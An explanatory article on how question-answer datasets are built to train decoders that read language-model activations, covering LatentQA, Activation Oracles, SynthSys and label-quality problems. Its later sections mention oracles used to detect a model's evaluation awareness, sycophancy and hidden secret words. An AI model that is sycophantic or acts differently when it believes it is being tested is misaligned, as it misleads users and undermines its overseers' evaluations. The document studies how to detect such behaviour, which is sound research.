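# Building question-answer datasets for training models to read activations

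## What does a dataset of activations, questions and answers contain?

Large language models compute their replies through long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. These carry information about what the model is doing, but a person can learn almost nothing by looking at them. Since 2024, several groups have tried to make activations easier to interpret by training a second language model, the decoder, to take activations from the model under study, the target model, and answer questions about them in plain language. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) gave the task its name, which is short for question answering about latents, another word for activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) later trained decoders on a wider mix of data and called them activation oracles. Both groups needed a dataset in which each example contains some activations,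 a question, and the answer the decoder should give, called the label.

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In Llama-3-8B, the target model in most of Pan and colleagues' experiments, the list has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, can write layer *l* in two lines:

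ĥ(l) = Attention(h(l−1)) + h(l−1)

h(l) = MLP(ĥ(l)) + ĥ(l)

Here h(l) is the token's vector after layer *l*. This running total is called the residual stream, and an activation is its value at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

Activations are worth reading because attention lets a token's activation include information from earlier in the prompt. If a prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate and then asks what colour the sky is, the activation over "sky" can contain information about the pirate instruction.

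### One example in full

The example below comes from Pan and colleagues' training data.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Text given to the target model | "In your next reply, please try to evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris." |
| Activations | One vector of 4,096 numbers for each token of that text, taken from layer 15 |
| Question | "In what way does the assistant craft its responses to the user?" |
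| Label | "The assistant crafts responses that briefly highlight a sense of self-assured victory." |

This example is fairly easy because the activations come from the instruction itself, so the decoder could answer correctly just by recovering the word "hubris". A harder example uses the same instruction but gives the decoder only the activations of the next user message, in which someone hesitates over setting ambitious goals. The question is about how the model will talk about past difficulties, and the labeled answer is that it will do so with an air of superiority and ease. The user's message doesn't mention pride, so the decoder can only find it in whatever information attention carried over from the instruction. A language model wrote all the text in both examples, including the labels, which it based on the instruction and the dialogue without access to the activations.

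Karvonen and colleagues keep the same parts but vary them more. An example may contain a single activation or a run of dozens, taken from a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the target model. The question may be as simple as whether a film review is positive. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) drop the question in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*. They pair each vector with a short description and always place the vector in the same prompt.

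### How the decoder learns from it

Pan and colleagues start the decoder as a copy of the target model. They give it the activations and the question, and training then raises the probability that it assigns to the label. The quantity that training minimises is the cross-entropy on the label's tokens a₁, a₂ and so on:

loss = −Σ log p(aₜ | activations, question, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

Suppose a label has two tokens and the decoder gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.21. Pan and colleagues train only a LoRA, a set of small matrices added to the decoder's existing weights, and leave the target model unchanged. The loss measures only how well the decoder predicts the label's words, so when a label is false, the loss rewards the decoder for reproducing it and penalizes a true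 answer that disagrees with it. Training therefore depends on the labels being correct.

A language model normally takes tokens as input, so the activations need a place in the decoder's prompt. The usual solution is to write one placeholder token for each activation and change the placeholders' vectors while the decoder is running. Pan and colleagues use question marks as placeholders and replace their vectors with the activations. They tried 25 combinations of a layer to read from in the target model and a layer to write to in the decoder. Reading from layer 15 and writing to layer 0 gave the lowest loss on held-out examples, 1.013, while reading from layer 0 and writing to layer 30 gave the highest, 1.564. They attribute this to the middle layers holding the richest representations of meaning, and to an early write leaving the decoder more layers in which to process them. Reading from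 layer 15 and writing to layer 7 was almost as good, though, with a loss of 1.017.

Karvonen and colleagues add the activation to the placeholder's vector, after first rescaling it to the same length. With h for the placeholder's vector, v for the activation and |·| for the length of a vector, the rule is

h′ = h + |h| v/|v|

In an example with two entries instead of several thousand, h = (3, 4) and the activation v = (0, 2). The length of h is √(9 + 16) = 5 and the length of v is 2. Dividing v by its length gives (0, 1), multiplying by 5 gives (0, 5), and adding h gives (3, 9). Replacing h with v would have given (0, 2). If v had been (0, 200), the result would still be (3, 9), because rescaling keeps only the activation's direction. This is convenient when activations come from different layers with very different typical sizes, but the decoder loses any information that the size contained.

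Karvonen and colleagues made the change because they saw in training that, under replacement, the vectors at the placeholder positions had grown about 20-fold by the point of insertion at layer 0, and about 100,000-fold at layer 1. (Layers count from zero, so layer 1 is the second.) They wanted to insert at layer 1 because inserting at layer 0 did 1 to 11% worse on their tests with Llama-3.3-70B, the largest open model they used. On their two smaller open models, the choice of layer did not significantly affect the training loss. Addition does not seem essential, since their version for Claude Haiku 3.5, a closed model from Anthropic, still replaces the vector at layer 0 but fixes its length first.

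*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a newer design in which a trained adapter expands one activation into 64 vectors, which the decoder processes as if they were tokens. The adapter also converts the activation to the decoder's vector length, so the target model and the decoder can have different vector lengths.

### What sits on the disk

Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. A passage of 50 tokens yields 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers from a single layer. At two bytes each, they take up about 0.4 megabytes, while the text takes up a few hundred bytes. At that size, Pan and colleagues' 16,732 examples would come to roughly 7 gigabytes, which is easy to store, and a million examples would come to about 410 gigabytes. Karvonen and colleagues trained on about a million examples, although many of them contained only one activation.

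They avoid storing the activations by computing them during training. Their decoder is the target model plus a LoRA, so switching off the LoRA restores the target model. For each example, the program switches the LoRA off, runs the prompt, collects the activations, switches the LoRA back on and trains the decoder on the question and label. This requires an extra run of the target model for every example.

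A dataset of this kind can store only a prompt, the layer and token positions to read, a question and a label for each example. The same file would work with a different target model, but that model would produce different activations, and the labels might not be true of them.

### Why train a decoder at all

The established tool for reading activations is the linear probe. It multiplies each entry of an activation by a learned weight, sums the results and turns the sum into a probability, such as the probability that a sentence is true. A probe with several outputs can choose among several classes, but it cannot give an answer that nobody listed beforehand. Pan and colleagues tested whether a decoder could identify which famous person a model had secret instructions to imitate. They did not compare it with probes because a probe would have needed the list of people in advance. A probe also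 cannot take a question. Anthropic says in its account of Activation Oracles that each new property requires a new probe, whereas a decoder might serve as a probe "on demand" once someone describes the property in words. However, probes take almost no compute to run, and they are too simple to do much reasoning, so their outputs are less likely to be inferences that the target model never made.

The first attempts to get sentences out of activations involved no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run a model on one prompt, copy an activation from it, and paste the activation over a placeholder in a second prompt that invites a description. The second prompt might list a few subjects with a description of each and end with an "x" as the placeholder. They tested the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" at successive layers of Vicuna 13B. The model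 described a country in the United Kingdom when given the activation from layer 1 or 2, a royal title when given the one from layer 4 or 5, and Diana herself when given the one from layer 6. This sequence shows the model gradually combining the parts of a name, which a probe with fixed classes could hardly have shown.

Patchscopes also did well against probes on 12 tasks that required identifying an attribute of a subject, such as a country's currency. It was significantly more accurate on six and significantly less accurate on one. However, the scoring favored Patchscopes, because its answer counted if the right word appeared anywhere in up to 20 generated tokens, for any choice of layer to paste into, while the probe had to rank the right class first. Half the tasks also had fewer than 40 data points, very little data for training a probe.

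SelfIE is a similar method. Chen and colleagues ask the model to repeat or summarise a message, but they put five placeholders where the message should be and overwrite all five with the same activation at layer 3. On descriptions of simple text-game worlds, this recovered 60 to 80% of the information about the state of an object, about as much as a probe trained on 100 samples. However, the model kept writing after it had used up the information in the activation. Given an activation that represented Mount Everest, it might add that the mountain is a popular tourist attraction. Chen and colleagues therefore score each generated word by how much its probability drops when they leave the activation out.

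Both methods are brittle. In Patchscopes, the descriptions improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse, possibly because pasting at a later layer leaves the placeholder's own vectors in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to them. Pepper and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes to the scale of the pasted vector produced fluent descriptions with no basis in the activation. Pan and colleagues attribute the brittleness to the model's early layers having only ever processed token vectors, which are distributed differently from activations in the middle of the network.

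Pepper and colleagues' own results support that diagnosis. They left the language model unchanged and trained only a scale factor and one fixed vector to add to every activation, a total of 4,097 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. On activations that stood for Wikipedia topics, the generated description pointed to the right topic 79% of the time, compared with 1% without training. So the untrained model already had much of the needed ability but lacked input in a usable form. Their loss results are weaker evidence. On a second kind of vector, the added vector alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement in loss. Because it is the same for every activation, some of that improvement may come only from matching the usual style of a label.

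Pan and colleagues, who did adapt the decoder's own layers with LoRA, compared their decoder with Patchscopes on six of the attribute tasks, using questions that had not appeared in training. On Llama-3-8B, their decoder averaged 70% and Patchscopes 32%. They also report a 32-point lead over linear probes, but this is much weaker evidence because they took the probe scores from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who had measured them on an older model, GPT-J.

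Shortly before LatentQA, Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024), in *Meta-Models*, trained Microsoft's small phi-2 model as a decoder for activations from Llama-3.1-8B. They substituted the activations for placeholders just after phi-2's embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. They trained phi-2 on questions about sentiment, emotion and language, then tested whether it could tell when Llama was lying. Without training, phi-2 was right about 20% of the time on questions where guessing would score 50%, so it presumably often failed to answer yes or no. Training on sentiment alone raised its accuracy to 75%. Training on all three subjects left it barely above chance, though with two runs per setting, the ranking of the mixtures may be noise. The labels in *Meta-Models* were all yes or no, so existing classification datasets could supply them. Pan and colleagues wanted answers in sentences,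 so they had to have the labels written.

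## How can a language model write the questions and answers?

A language model can't interpret a printed list of 4,096 activation values any better than a person can, so a model that writes labels needs another source of information. Pan and colleagues choose what the activations should be about before the target model computes them. They place an instruction, called the control prompt, before an ordinary user message, called the stimulus. A second language model then writes questions and answers about the control prompt. For example, if the control prompt tells the target model to speak like a pirate, the second model can write a question about the assistant's manner of speaking and answer it without seeing the activations.

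The writer is o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

### From a few seeds to 16,732 items

Pan and colleagues wrote some control prompts by hand, then used o1-preview to generate thousands more from them and remove duplicates. Removing duplicates matters because language models repeat themselves. A model generating thousands of personas will produce pirates and wizards again and again, and without deduplication the decoder would be trained on the same few labels in slightly different words.

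For each control prompt, o1-preview wrote a short dialogue in which a user sends the stimulus and an assistant replies according to the control prompt. The model then wrote questions and answers based on the control prompt and the dialogue. The control prompts fall into three groups.

| Group | What the control prompt does | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | Gives the target model some information | 8,703 | 52% |
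| Goals | Asks for replies with a certain quality or aim | 4,670 | 28% |
| Personas | Asks the target model to act as a certain character | 3,359 | 20% |

More than half of the dataset therefore trains the decoder to recover information that somebody put in the prompt. The rest is about how the target model will behave, which is what most people would want to learn from a decoder.

The questions come in two kinds. Descriptive questions ask what the control prompt makes the assistant do, such as how an assistant with "triumphant hubris" crafts its responses. Reasoning questions ask about something that follows from the control prompt but isn't stated in it. For example, the hubris instruction doesn't mention past difficulties, so o1-preview had to guess how a triumphant speaker would discuss them. Its guess was sensible, but another model given the same instruction might, for instance, deny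 ever having had any difficulties.

### Three versions of the same dialogue

One dialogue can produce three types of training data, depending on which activations the decoder receives. In the hubris example they look like this:

| Data type | Activations come from | Where the decoder can find the hubris |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The instruction | In the words of the instruction |
| Stimulus | The user's message about ambitious goals | Only in what attention carried over from the instruction |
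| Stimulus and completion | The user's message and the assistant's reply | In the tone of the reply, and in what attention carried over |

Pan and colleagues made three design decisions. The first was to hide the control prompt's activations from the decoder in the second and third types, which they call masking. Without masking, the decoder would learn to recognise words like "hubris" and would be of little use when the text it reads doesn't contain the reason for a model's behaviour.

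The target model processes the control prompt and the stimulus together, and the program then masks, or withholds, some of the resulting activations. If the program deleted the control prompt before running the target model, the prompt could not affect the stimulus activations.

With the control prompt in place, attention can leave a trace. For the token at position *i*, a simplified version of the attention step is

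Attention(h)ᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ V hⱼ, summed over all positions j ≤ i

Here V is a matrix that the model learned in training, and the weights wᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, determine how much token *i* takes from each earlier token and from itself. Suppose a token in the stimulus has the vector (2, 1) and gives a weight of 0.25 to a control token and 0.75 to itself. Suppose also that V turns the control token's vector into (0, 4) and the stimulus token's into (1, 0). The attention output is 0.25 × (0, 4) + 0.75 × (1, 0) = (0.75, 1). The layer adds this to the stimulus token's vector, which becomes (2.75, 2).

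If a prompt that asks for humility replaces the control prompt, and V turns its token into (0, −4), the same calculation gives (2.75, 0). The user's message hasn't changed, but the second entry of its activation depends on which instruction came before it. A decoder trained on many such cases can learn what the difference means. In a real model, the trace spreads over thousands of entries and builds up over many layers. It is absent before the first layer, where a token's vector depends only on the token. This is one reason to read from a middle layer such as layer 15.

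However, the target model could follow the control prompt perfectly without storing any useful information about it in the activations on the user's message, because each token of the reply can attend directly to the control prompt. In that case, the dataset would still contain a label about hubris for that message, and the decoder would have to guess it.

The second decision was to mix the three data types. Control data is the easiest and teaches the decoder to put the content of an activation into words. Stimulus data teaches it to predict behaviour before the target model has written anything, which would help catch a bad reply in advance. Only the third type includes activations from the assistant's side of the conversation. A decoder trained only on user messages would see activations unlike its training data when someone asked it about a reply.

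The third decision was to have o1-preview write the reply as part of the dialogue, because a stronger model is more likely to follow the control prompt. A small model like Llama-3-8B might respond to the hubris instruction with ordinary encouragement, and the decoder would then learn to describe the activations of a modest reply as triumphant.

The fix has a drawback: the target model now reads a reply it didn't write, so its activations may differ from those it would have had while writing its own, especially if the text is unlike anything it would say. The fix also does little for the stimulus data, where the label describes how the assistant is going to behave but is based on what o1-preview wrote. If Llama-3-8B would have ignored the instruction, the label is wrong about that model, however faithfully the written reply follows the instruction.

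### What the decoder could read

In Pan and colleagues' test with hidden personas, the decoder was better than both GPT-4 and SelfIE at identifying the famous person the target model was imitating. GPT-4 was given only text.

The comparison with GPT-4 is the more interesting of the two, because a persona that is obvious from the conversation can be named without access to activations. But the result is hard to interpret because the decoder had trained on 3,359 personas, while GPT-4 had no training for the task. Some of the gap may therefore come from training rather than access to activations. Giving GPT-4 the same training on text would have separated the two explanations.

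The other test used the six attribute tasks from Patchscopes. On an older model, the decoder scored an average of 32.2 points higher than probes, although it did worse on athletes' playing positions (65.2% against the probe's 75.9%). Overall, training on a dataset about personas, goals and supplied information also enabled the decoder to answer factual questions. This doesn't show that each activation contained the relevant fact, because the decoder is a copy of the target model. If an activation identifies the athlete in the prompt, the decoder may recall the athlete's position from its own weights.

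### Checking what the target model does

Pan and colleagues' labels assume that the target model acts on its control prompt. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce check this for every example. They study what a model assumes about its user, such as the user's age, religion or nationality.

Their dataset, SynthSys, covers 80 such attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. For each value, a language model generates system prompts (background instructions that come before the conversation) that reveal the value directly or indirectly. One describes a user who exercises a few times a month. For each attribute, a language model also generates user messages that a good assistant would answer differently depending on the value. For example, a user might ask how many calories to eat per day, which depends on how much they exercise.

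Choi and colleagues then have the target model answer, and they work out what its answers take for granted. They call this the model's revealed belief. If someone asks what to wear to a wedding and the model recommends a dress, it has probably assumed that the user is a woman. The procedure for measuring a revealed belief goes as follows:

1. The target model writes two replies to the same prompts.
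2. A judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each reply and answers a multiple-choice question about which value the assistant assumed. One of the options is "none of the above".
3. The judge repeats this with the options in ten different orders, because the order can affect its choice. (Gender has few enough options that there are only six orders.)
4. The program averages the judge's probabilities over all replies and orders. This gives a probability p(a) for each value *a*.

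An example stays in the dataset only if the value in the system prompt has the highest probability, and if

p(a) > p₀(a) + 0.01

where p₀(a) is the result of the same procedure with an empty system prompt. The second condition deals with default assumptions. Models often assume that a user is American, for example. Suppose that the system prompt indicates an American user and p(a) is 0.90, but p₀(a) is 0.895. The model would have given much the same answer without the system prompt, so the example is thrown out. If p(a) is 0.55 and p₀(a) is 0.20, the system prompt has clearly made a difference and the example stays.

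A margin of 0.01 is small for an average over two replies. Two fresh replies to the same prompt could easily differ by more than that, so some examples must pass by luck. The requirement that the right value rank first probably accounts for most of the filtering.

Even so, the filter removed most of the data. For Llama-3.1-8B, 78,964 of 399,232 examples (20%) passed, and for Llama-3.1-70B, 109,514 of 421,632 (26%) did. These failure rates can't be applied to Pan and colleagues' labels, because their control prompts mostly tell the model how to behave or give it information to use. A SynthSys system prompt only mentions a fact about the user, and the model may reasonably answer without relying on it. Some examples also failed because the user's message was a poor test or the judge made a mistake. Still, the results show that a model doesn't always act on what is in its prompt.

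After this filter, the program randomly picks one of two stronger models, OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, for each example. The chosen model checks again that the target model's reply shows the attribute, then writes four questions with answers. Choi and colleagues run this step twice, once for questions of all formats and once for multiple choice only. For Llama-3.1-8B, the two runs produced 244,692 and 244,992 questions from 66,697 different examples. For Llama-3.1-70B, they produced 353,632 and 353,336 from 95,166.

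The question writer in this pipeline receives the attribute, both prompts and a reply from the target model, whereas o1-preview receives no output from the target model. The decoder receives only the activations of the user's message, which prevents it from reading the answer in the system prompt, as in Pan and colleagues' stimulus data.

Choi and colleagues also trained decoders on unfiltered data to test whether the filter helped. These decoders generally read attributes about as well as those trained on filtered data, or worse, and they often deteriorated as training went on. Choi and colleagues point out that the filter also removes examples that are bad in other ways, so the comparison can't show that false beliefs were the problem.

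A better argument for labels based on behaviour comes from PRISM, a collection of real conversations with users who stated their gender and other details in a survey. Choi and colleagues kept the conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B revealed the same belief about the user's gender when asked for a biography of the user and when asked for an obituary. Their decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for simply asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, and here it beat a linear probe trained on the users' actual gender. A decoder or probe trained on facts about the users will partly miss what the model believes about them. The probe was at a disadvantage, though, because it used activations from only five tokens, while the decoder used those from the user's whole last message.

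Choi and colleagues also trained a decoder for Llama-3.1-8B on Pan and colleagues' original data. One pass through that dataset took just over 500 steps of 128 examples each, or about 64,000 examples, which is roughly four questions per control prompt. Although this decoder had no special training on user attributes, it did about as well on PRISM as the decoders trained on SynthSys. It was close to perfect on SelfDescribe, a test in which users reveal their attributes through remarks such as saying they like kimchi stew.

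The decoder trained on SelfDescribe did slightly worse on SynthSys than the decoders trained on SynthSys itself. The location of the clue may explain this. In SelfDescribe, the clue is in the message whose activations the decoder reads, so the decoder can answer by recognising words, whereas in SynthSys the clue is in the system prompt, and the decoder depends on the information that attention carried over from there. Training on SynthSys may have made the other decoders better at detecting this information. But they were also trained on prompts in exactly this format, which might be enough to explain their small lead.

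### Writing questions about ordinary passages

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* describes a simpler approach, in which a language model writes questions about the content of existing texts. This doesn't require changing the target model's behaviour. The corpus has 17 sources, 15 of them with generated questions. The other two, one of gendered texts and one of texts with named entities, appear only in an earlier training stage, where the adapter learns to reconstruct a passage from its activation.

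Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, writes the questions and answers. Its input is a passage of at most 64 tokens and a hint about what to ask. The input doesn't include the activation or anything the target model wrote. Qwen3-14B produced 950,716 questions from 244,662 passages, or just under four per passage.

| Source of the passages | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| News and scientific abstracts | 386,115 | 41% |
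| Film reviews and tweets | 229,637 | 24% |
| Wikipedia | 194,976 | 21% |
| Requests to chatbots | 75,326 | 8% |
| Control prompts in the style of LatentQA | 64,662 | 7% |

In the last row, the control prompt is one more passage for the decoder to interpret, whereas Pan and colleagues use a control prompt to change how the target model responds to something else.

For Wikipedia passages, the writer produces up to four questions, each about a single fact. Depending on the subject, a hint suggests asking about a person's nationality, profession or dates, or about an organisation's founding or leaders. For most other passages, the writer produces a one-sentence summary and one to three questions about things like the topic, the mood or the speaker's attitude. During training, the program pairs each summary with one of 51 differently worded requests, so that the decoder doesn't depend on one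 wording.

The main danger is that the decoder can answer questions like these without using the activation. If a question asks when Marie Curie was born, any decent language model can answer it from memory, so the writer has to say "this person" or "this place" instead of giving a name. Questions can't be longer than 15 words or repeat four or more words in a row from the passage.

Another rule applies to sources that already have labels, such as film reviews marked as positive or negative. The writer has access to the label and must write at least one question about it, but the answer can't contain the label or a close synonym. It must describe the reviewer's attitude using phrases from the passage. Otherwise the decoder could learn only to classify activations as positive or negative, which a linear probe does with less compute.

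The three pipelines differ most in what the writer gets to see:

| Pipeline | Writer | What the writer sees | What the decoder reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | o1-preview | The control prompt and a dialogue written by o1-preview | The control prompt, the stimulus, or the stimulus and reply |
| Choi and colleagues | o3 or Claude Sonnet 4 | The attribute, both prompts and the target model's own reply | The user's message |
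| *Universal Activation Verbalizer* | Qwen3-14B | A passage and a hint | A single activation |

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* tests how well the rules against leaks work by removing the activation input from a trained decoder, so that it has only the question. On questions about topic, mood and attitude, this decoder still did much better than an untrained one, presumably because it had learned what sort of answer each sort of question tends to have. On factual questions and summaries, it did far worse than the full system, which suggests that those do require the activation. The rules seem to have worked better for factual questions than for those about topic, mood and attitude, even though the model writing the questions was instructed to avoid stock ones such as "What is the overall tone?"

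The full system's answers were often only roughly right. Two language models judged samples of 50 answers per task against the original passages, scoring topic and detail separately from 0 to 5. For factual questions, 64 to 70% of the answers scored at least 3 for topic, but only 24 to 30% did so for detail. Summaries were much worse, at 8 to 16% for topic and 4 to 6% for detail. A single activation may not hold enough information to summarise a whole passage, in which case writing the questions more carefully would not improve the summaries.

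It is also hard to say how much the 950,716 questions contributed. On activations from Qwen3-4B, the new system scored 0.344 on BERTScore, which measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer, while a LatentQA decoder scored 0.327. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the two systems also differ in architecture. The new system should have had an advantage because the test passages came from the same 15 sources as its training questions.

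One of the published failures suggests that the labels may also contain errors. The passage is a news item reporting that Syria, under pressure to leave Lebanon, had pulled its security forces out of several locations and redeployed them elsewhere. The decoder wrongly answered with a story about Lebanese forces and a refugee camp. But the reference answer says that the Syrian forces left Beirut and northern Lebanon for the east of the country, and the printed passage names none of these places. The printed passage may be shorter than the one Qwen3-14B was given. If it isn't, Qwen3-14B added these details itself, and even a decoder that recovered every word of the passage would have scored lower for omitting them.

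## Why is there no ground truth for what an activation means?

Pan and colleagues modelled their pipeline on the one in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which was built to train a model to answer questions about pictures. The label writer there couldn't see the pictures either. It was a text-only version of GPT-4, which wrote most of a dataset of 158,000 examples using a few captions for each picture and a list of objects with their coordinates. For a picture of people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground car park, GPT-4's description mentions a backpack near the left rear wheel. None of the captions mentions a wheel, so GPT-4 must have inferred this from the coordinates. It may be wrong, but anyone can check by looking at the picture.

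Such errors can also be repaired. In *To See is to Believe*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) warned that answers based on captions could contradict the picture. They had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write 220,000 new examples from the pictures. Training a model on these instead of Liu and colleagues' data raised its score from 70.7 to 76.7 on one benchmark and from 35.4 to 40.2 on another, although the new dataset's larger size may explain part of the gain.

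Nobody can repair labels for activations in this way. The obvious replacement for GPT-4V is a decoder, which learns from the same labels that need checking. People also can't check a decoder's answer against 4,096 numbers the way they can check GPT-4V's answer against a picture. A label for an activation is therefore a pseudo-label, meaning that somebody inferred it from something other than the activation. These labels have four main sources, each of which leaves a different question open.

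| Source | Example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Input text | The passage is about a physicist | Did the activation keep this information? |
| Instruction | The prompt asks for pirate speech | Would the target model obey? |
| Later output | The reply recommends a dress | Had the model already assumed a female user when it processed the question? |
| Intervention | Changing the activation changes the reply | Which words correctly describe what changed? |

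### Three ways for a label to be correct

Take the label "The assistant will speak like a pirate", paired with the activations of a user's question about the colour of the sky. This label could be correct in three senses:

- The information is recoverable: with enough data and computing power, someone could predict the label from the activations.
- The target model represents the information in the form that the question assumes. Here, the activations would have to encode a manner of speaking, and not just a trace of the word "pirate" from the instruction.
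- The target model uses the information, so that removing it from these activations would make the reply sound less like a pirate's.

Most people who ask a decoder questions want to know what the target model represents or uses. But the training loss only rewards the decoder for predicting labels, and it can do that with information that is recoverable from the activation even if the target model doesn't use it.

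Researchers already ask activation oracles questions that assume much more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The paper gives the model's activations to an activation oracle and asks, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" In one version, it tells the oracle to answer with one of the two words and compares the scores for each, using both orders of the options because the order can bias the answer. The question still assumes that the model has a belief about whether it is being tested. The activation might only contain the information that the prompt looks like a programming exercise. The oracle would still have to score one word higher, probably "evaluation", and the result would look just like evidence of a belief.

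Even a probe with near-perfect accuracy can leave it unclear what a model represents. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon". Linear probes could identify the word from a copy's activations almost every time, even when the prompt had nothing to do with it. However, the activations for training and testing the probes came from the same copies. A probe could have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word, since fine-tuning may leave other traces in a model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva acknowledge this and conclude only that the activations contain a reliable signature that goes along with the word.

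### What linear probes had already shown

Researchers who study probes have argued about this problem for years. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from its activation in ELMo, an older language model. They then replaced the real tags with random ones, keeping each word's tag the same wherever it appeared, so "cat" might always be a verb and "run" always an adverb. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe could only predict them by memorising which tag went with each word.

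| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The two probes predict real tags equally well, but the small network predicts meaningless tags almost as well as real ones. Its success on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. If an activation preserves the whole input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A decoder with eight billion parameters is much more powerful than either probe.

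Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points) than on the first (26.0). The first layer may have given higher accuracy only because word identity is easier to read from it. Pan and colleagues chose layer 15 because it gave the lowest loss. This is a sensible way to pick a layer for predicting labels, but it doesn't show that layer 15 is where the target model represents what the labels describe.

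*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to random tags as a test because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real language, but always has the same tag in the random version. Memorisation is then the best strategy for the random task, so the two tasks aren't comparable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a language model as its probe, which makes it more similar to today's decoders. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, yet the paper's other tests had ranked it the most selective. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. These are good objections to selectivity as a measurement, but raw accuracy still can't separate what the probe learned from what the model represents.

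A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe recovers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several experiments on this question. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech and removed the information the probes relied on from the activations. They then measured how well the model could still predict words. Removing a property that probes predicted accurately didn't always do much harm. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted activations to help a probe predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and the language model got better at sentences designed to test this. So models use some of the information that probes can recover and ignore the rest.

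Belinkov also warns that choosing a property in advance can bias a probe's results. Decoders have the same problem because someone still has to choose the question, and the question can contain an assumption about how the model works, as the one about evaluation and deployment does.

### From an instruction to an activation

LatentQA labels can go wrong at several points between the instruction and the activation. In the hubris example, the label about past difficulties describes what the model "should" do. Pan and colleagues publish their prompts in paraphrased form, and in these they ask o1-preview how the model should behave, given its goal. The answer describes what the instruction requires. Treating it as a description of the activations on the user's message requires four assumptions.

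One assumption is that o1-preview and the target model understand the instruction the same way. Another is that the target model, which only reads o1-preview's dialogue, would also have followed the instruction. Choi and colleagues check the second assumption for each example, but Pan and colleagues don't.

The third is that the information has reached the activations the decoder receives. Pan and colleagues deliberately make this harder by telling o1-preview that the user's message must not refer to the instruction. The question can then be answered from the activations only if attention carried over enough information from the instruction. The input to the published prompt for descriptive questions contains the instruction and an invented reply in which the assistant agrees to follow it, but not the user's message. The prompt would therefore produce the same sort of label whatever message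 came next, including one that gave the model being read no reason to process the instruction yet.

The last assumption is the least likely to hold. The user hasn't brought up past difficulties, so the target model has little reason to have worked out how it would discuss them. A decoder can still give the labelled answer by detecting hubris and then reasoning about how a proud speaker would talk, but the decoder would then have done the reasoning that the label attributes to the target model.

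### What a decoder learns from unanswerable questions

A label that nobody could predict from the activation doesn't simply go to waste. It teaches the decoder to guess, and the training loss shows why. For a given activation and question, let p be the true frequencies of the possible answers and d the probabilities that the decoder assigns to them. The average cross-entropy loss is then

average loss = −Σ p(answer | activation, question) × log d(answer | activation, question)

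summed over all answers. This is smallest when d equals p. If the activation contains nothing relevant, knowing it doesn't change the frequencies, and the best possible decoder outputs

p(answer | activation, question) = p(answer | question)

In other words, the decoder falls back on how often each answer goes with that question in the training data.

Suppose the question is which food the assistant will recommend, and the activations contain no information about food. In the training data, 40% of the labels are "pizza", and six other foods make up 10% each. The table compares three decoders, treating every answer as a single token.

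| Decoder | Pizza | Each other food | "I can't tell" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the frequencies | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.017 | 0 | 2.50 |
| Sometimes hedges | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 1.85 |

Training favours a decoder whose probabilities match how often each answer appears in the training data. It penalises both overconfidence and hedging, because "I can't tell" is never the label. Pan and colleagues read answers by greedy decoding, taking the most probable token at each step. The best decoder would therefore answer "pizza" every time. It would be wrong in 60% of cases, and nothing in the answer would show that it was a guess.

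The probabilities still contain the uncertainty that greedy decoding hides. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with yes-or-no questions in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. Decoders based on Qwen models often answer "No" regardless of the question. When asked whether the target model was being sycophantic, or telling users what they want to hear, the original activation oracle was right only 50% of the time. But when a random sycophantic case was compared with a random honest one, the oracle leaned further towards "Yes" for the sycophantic case 83% of the time, so the activations did contain information about sycophancy that the most probable answer didn't show.

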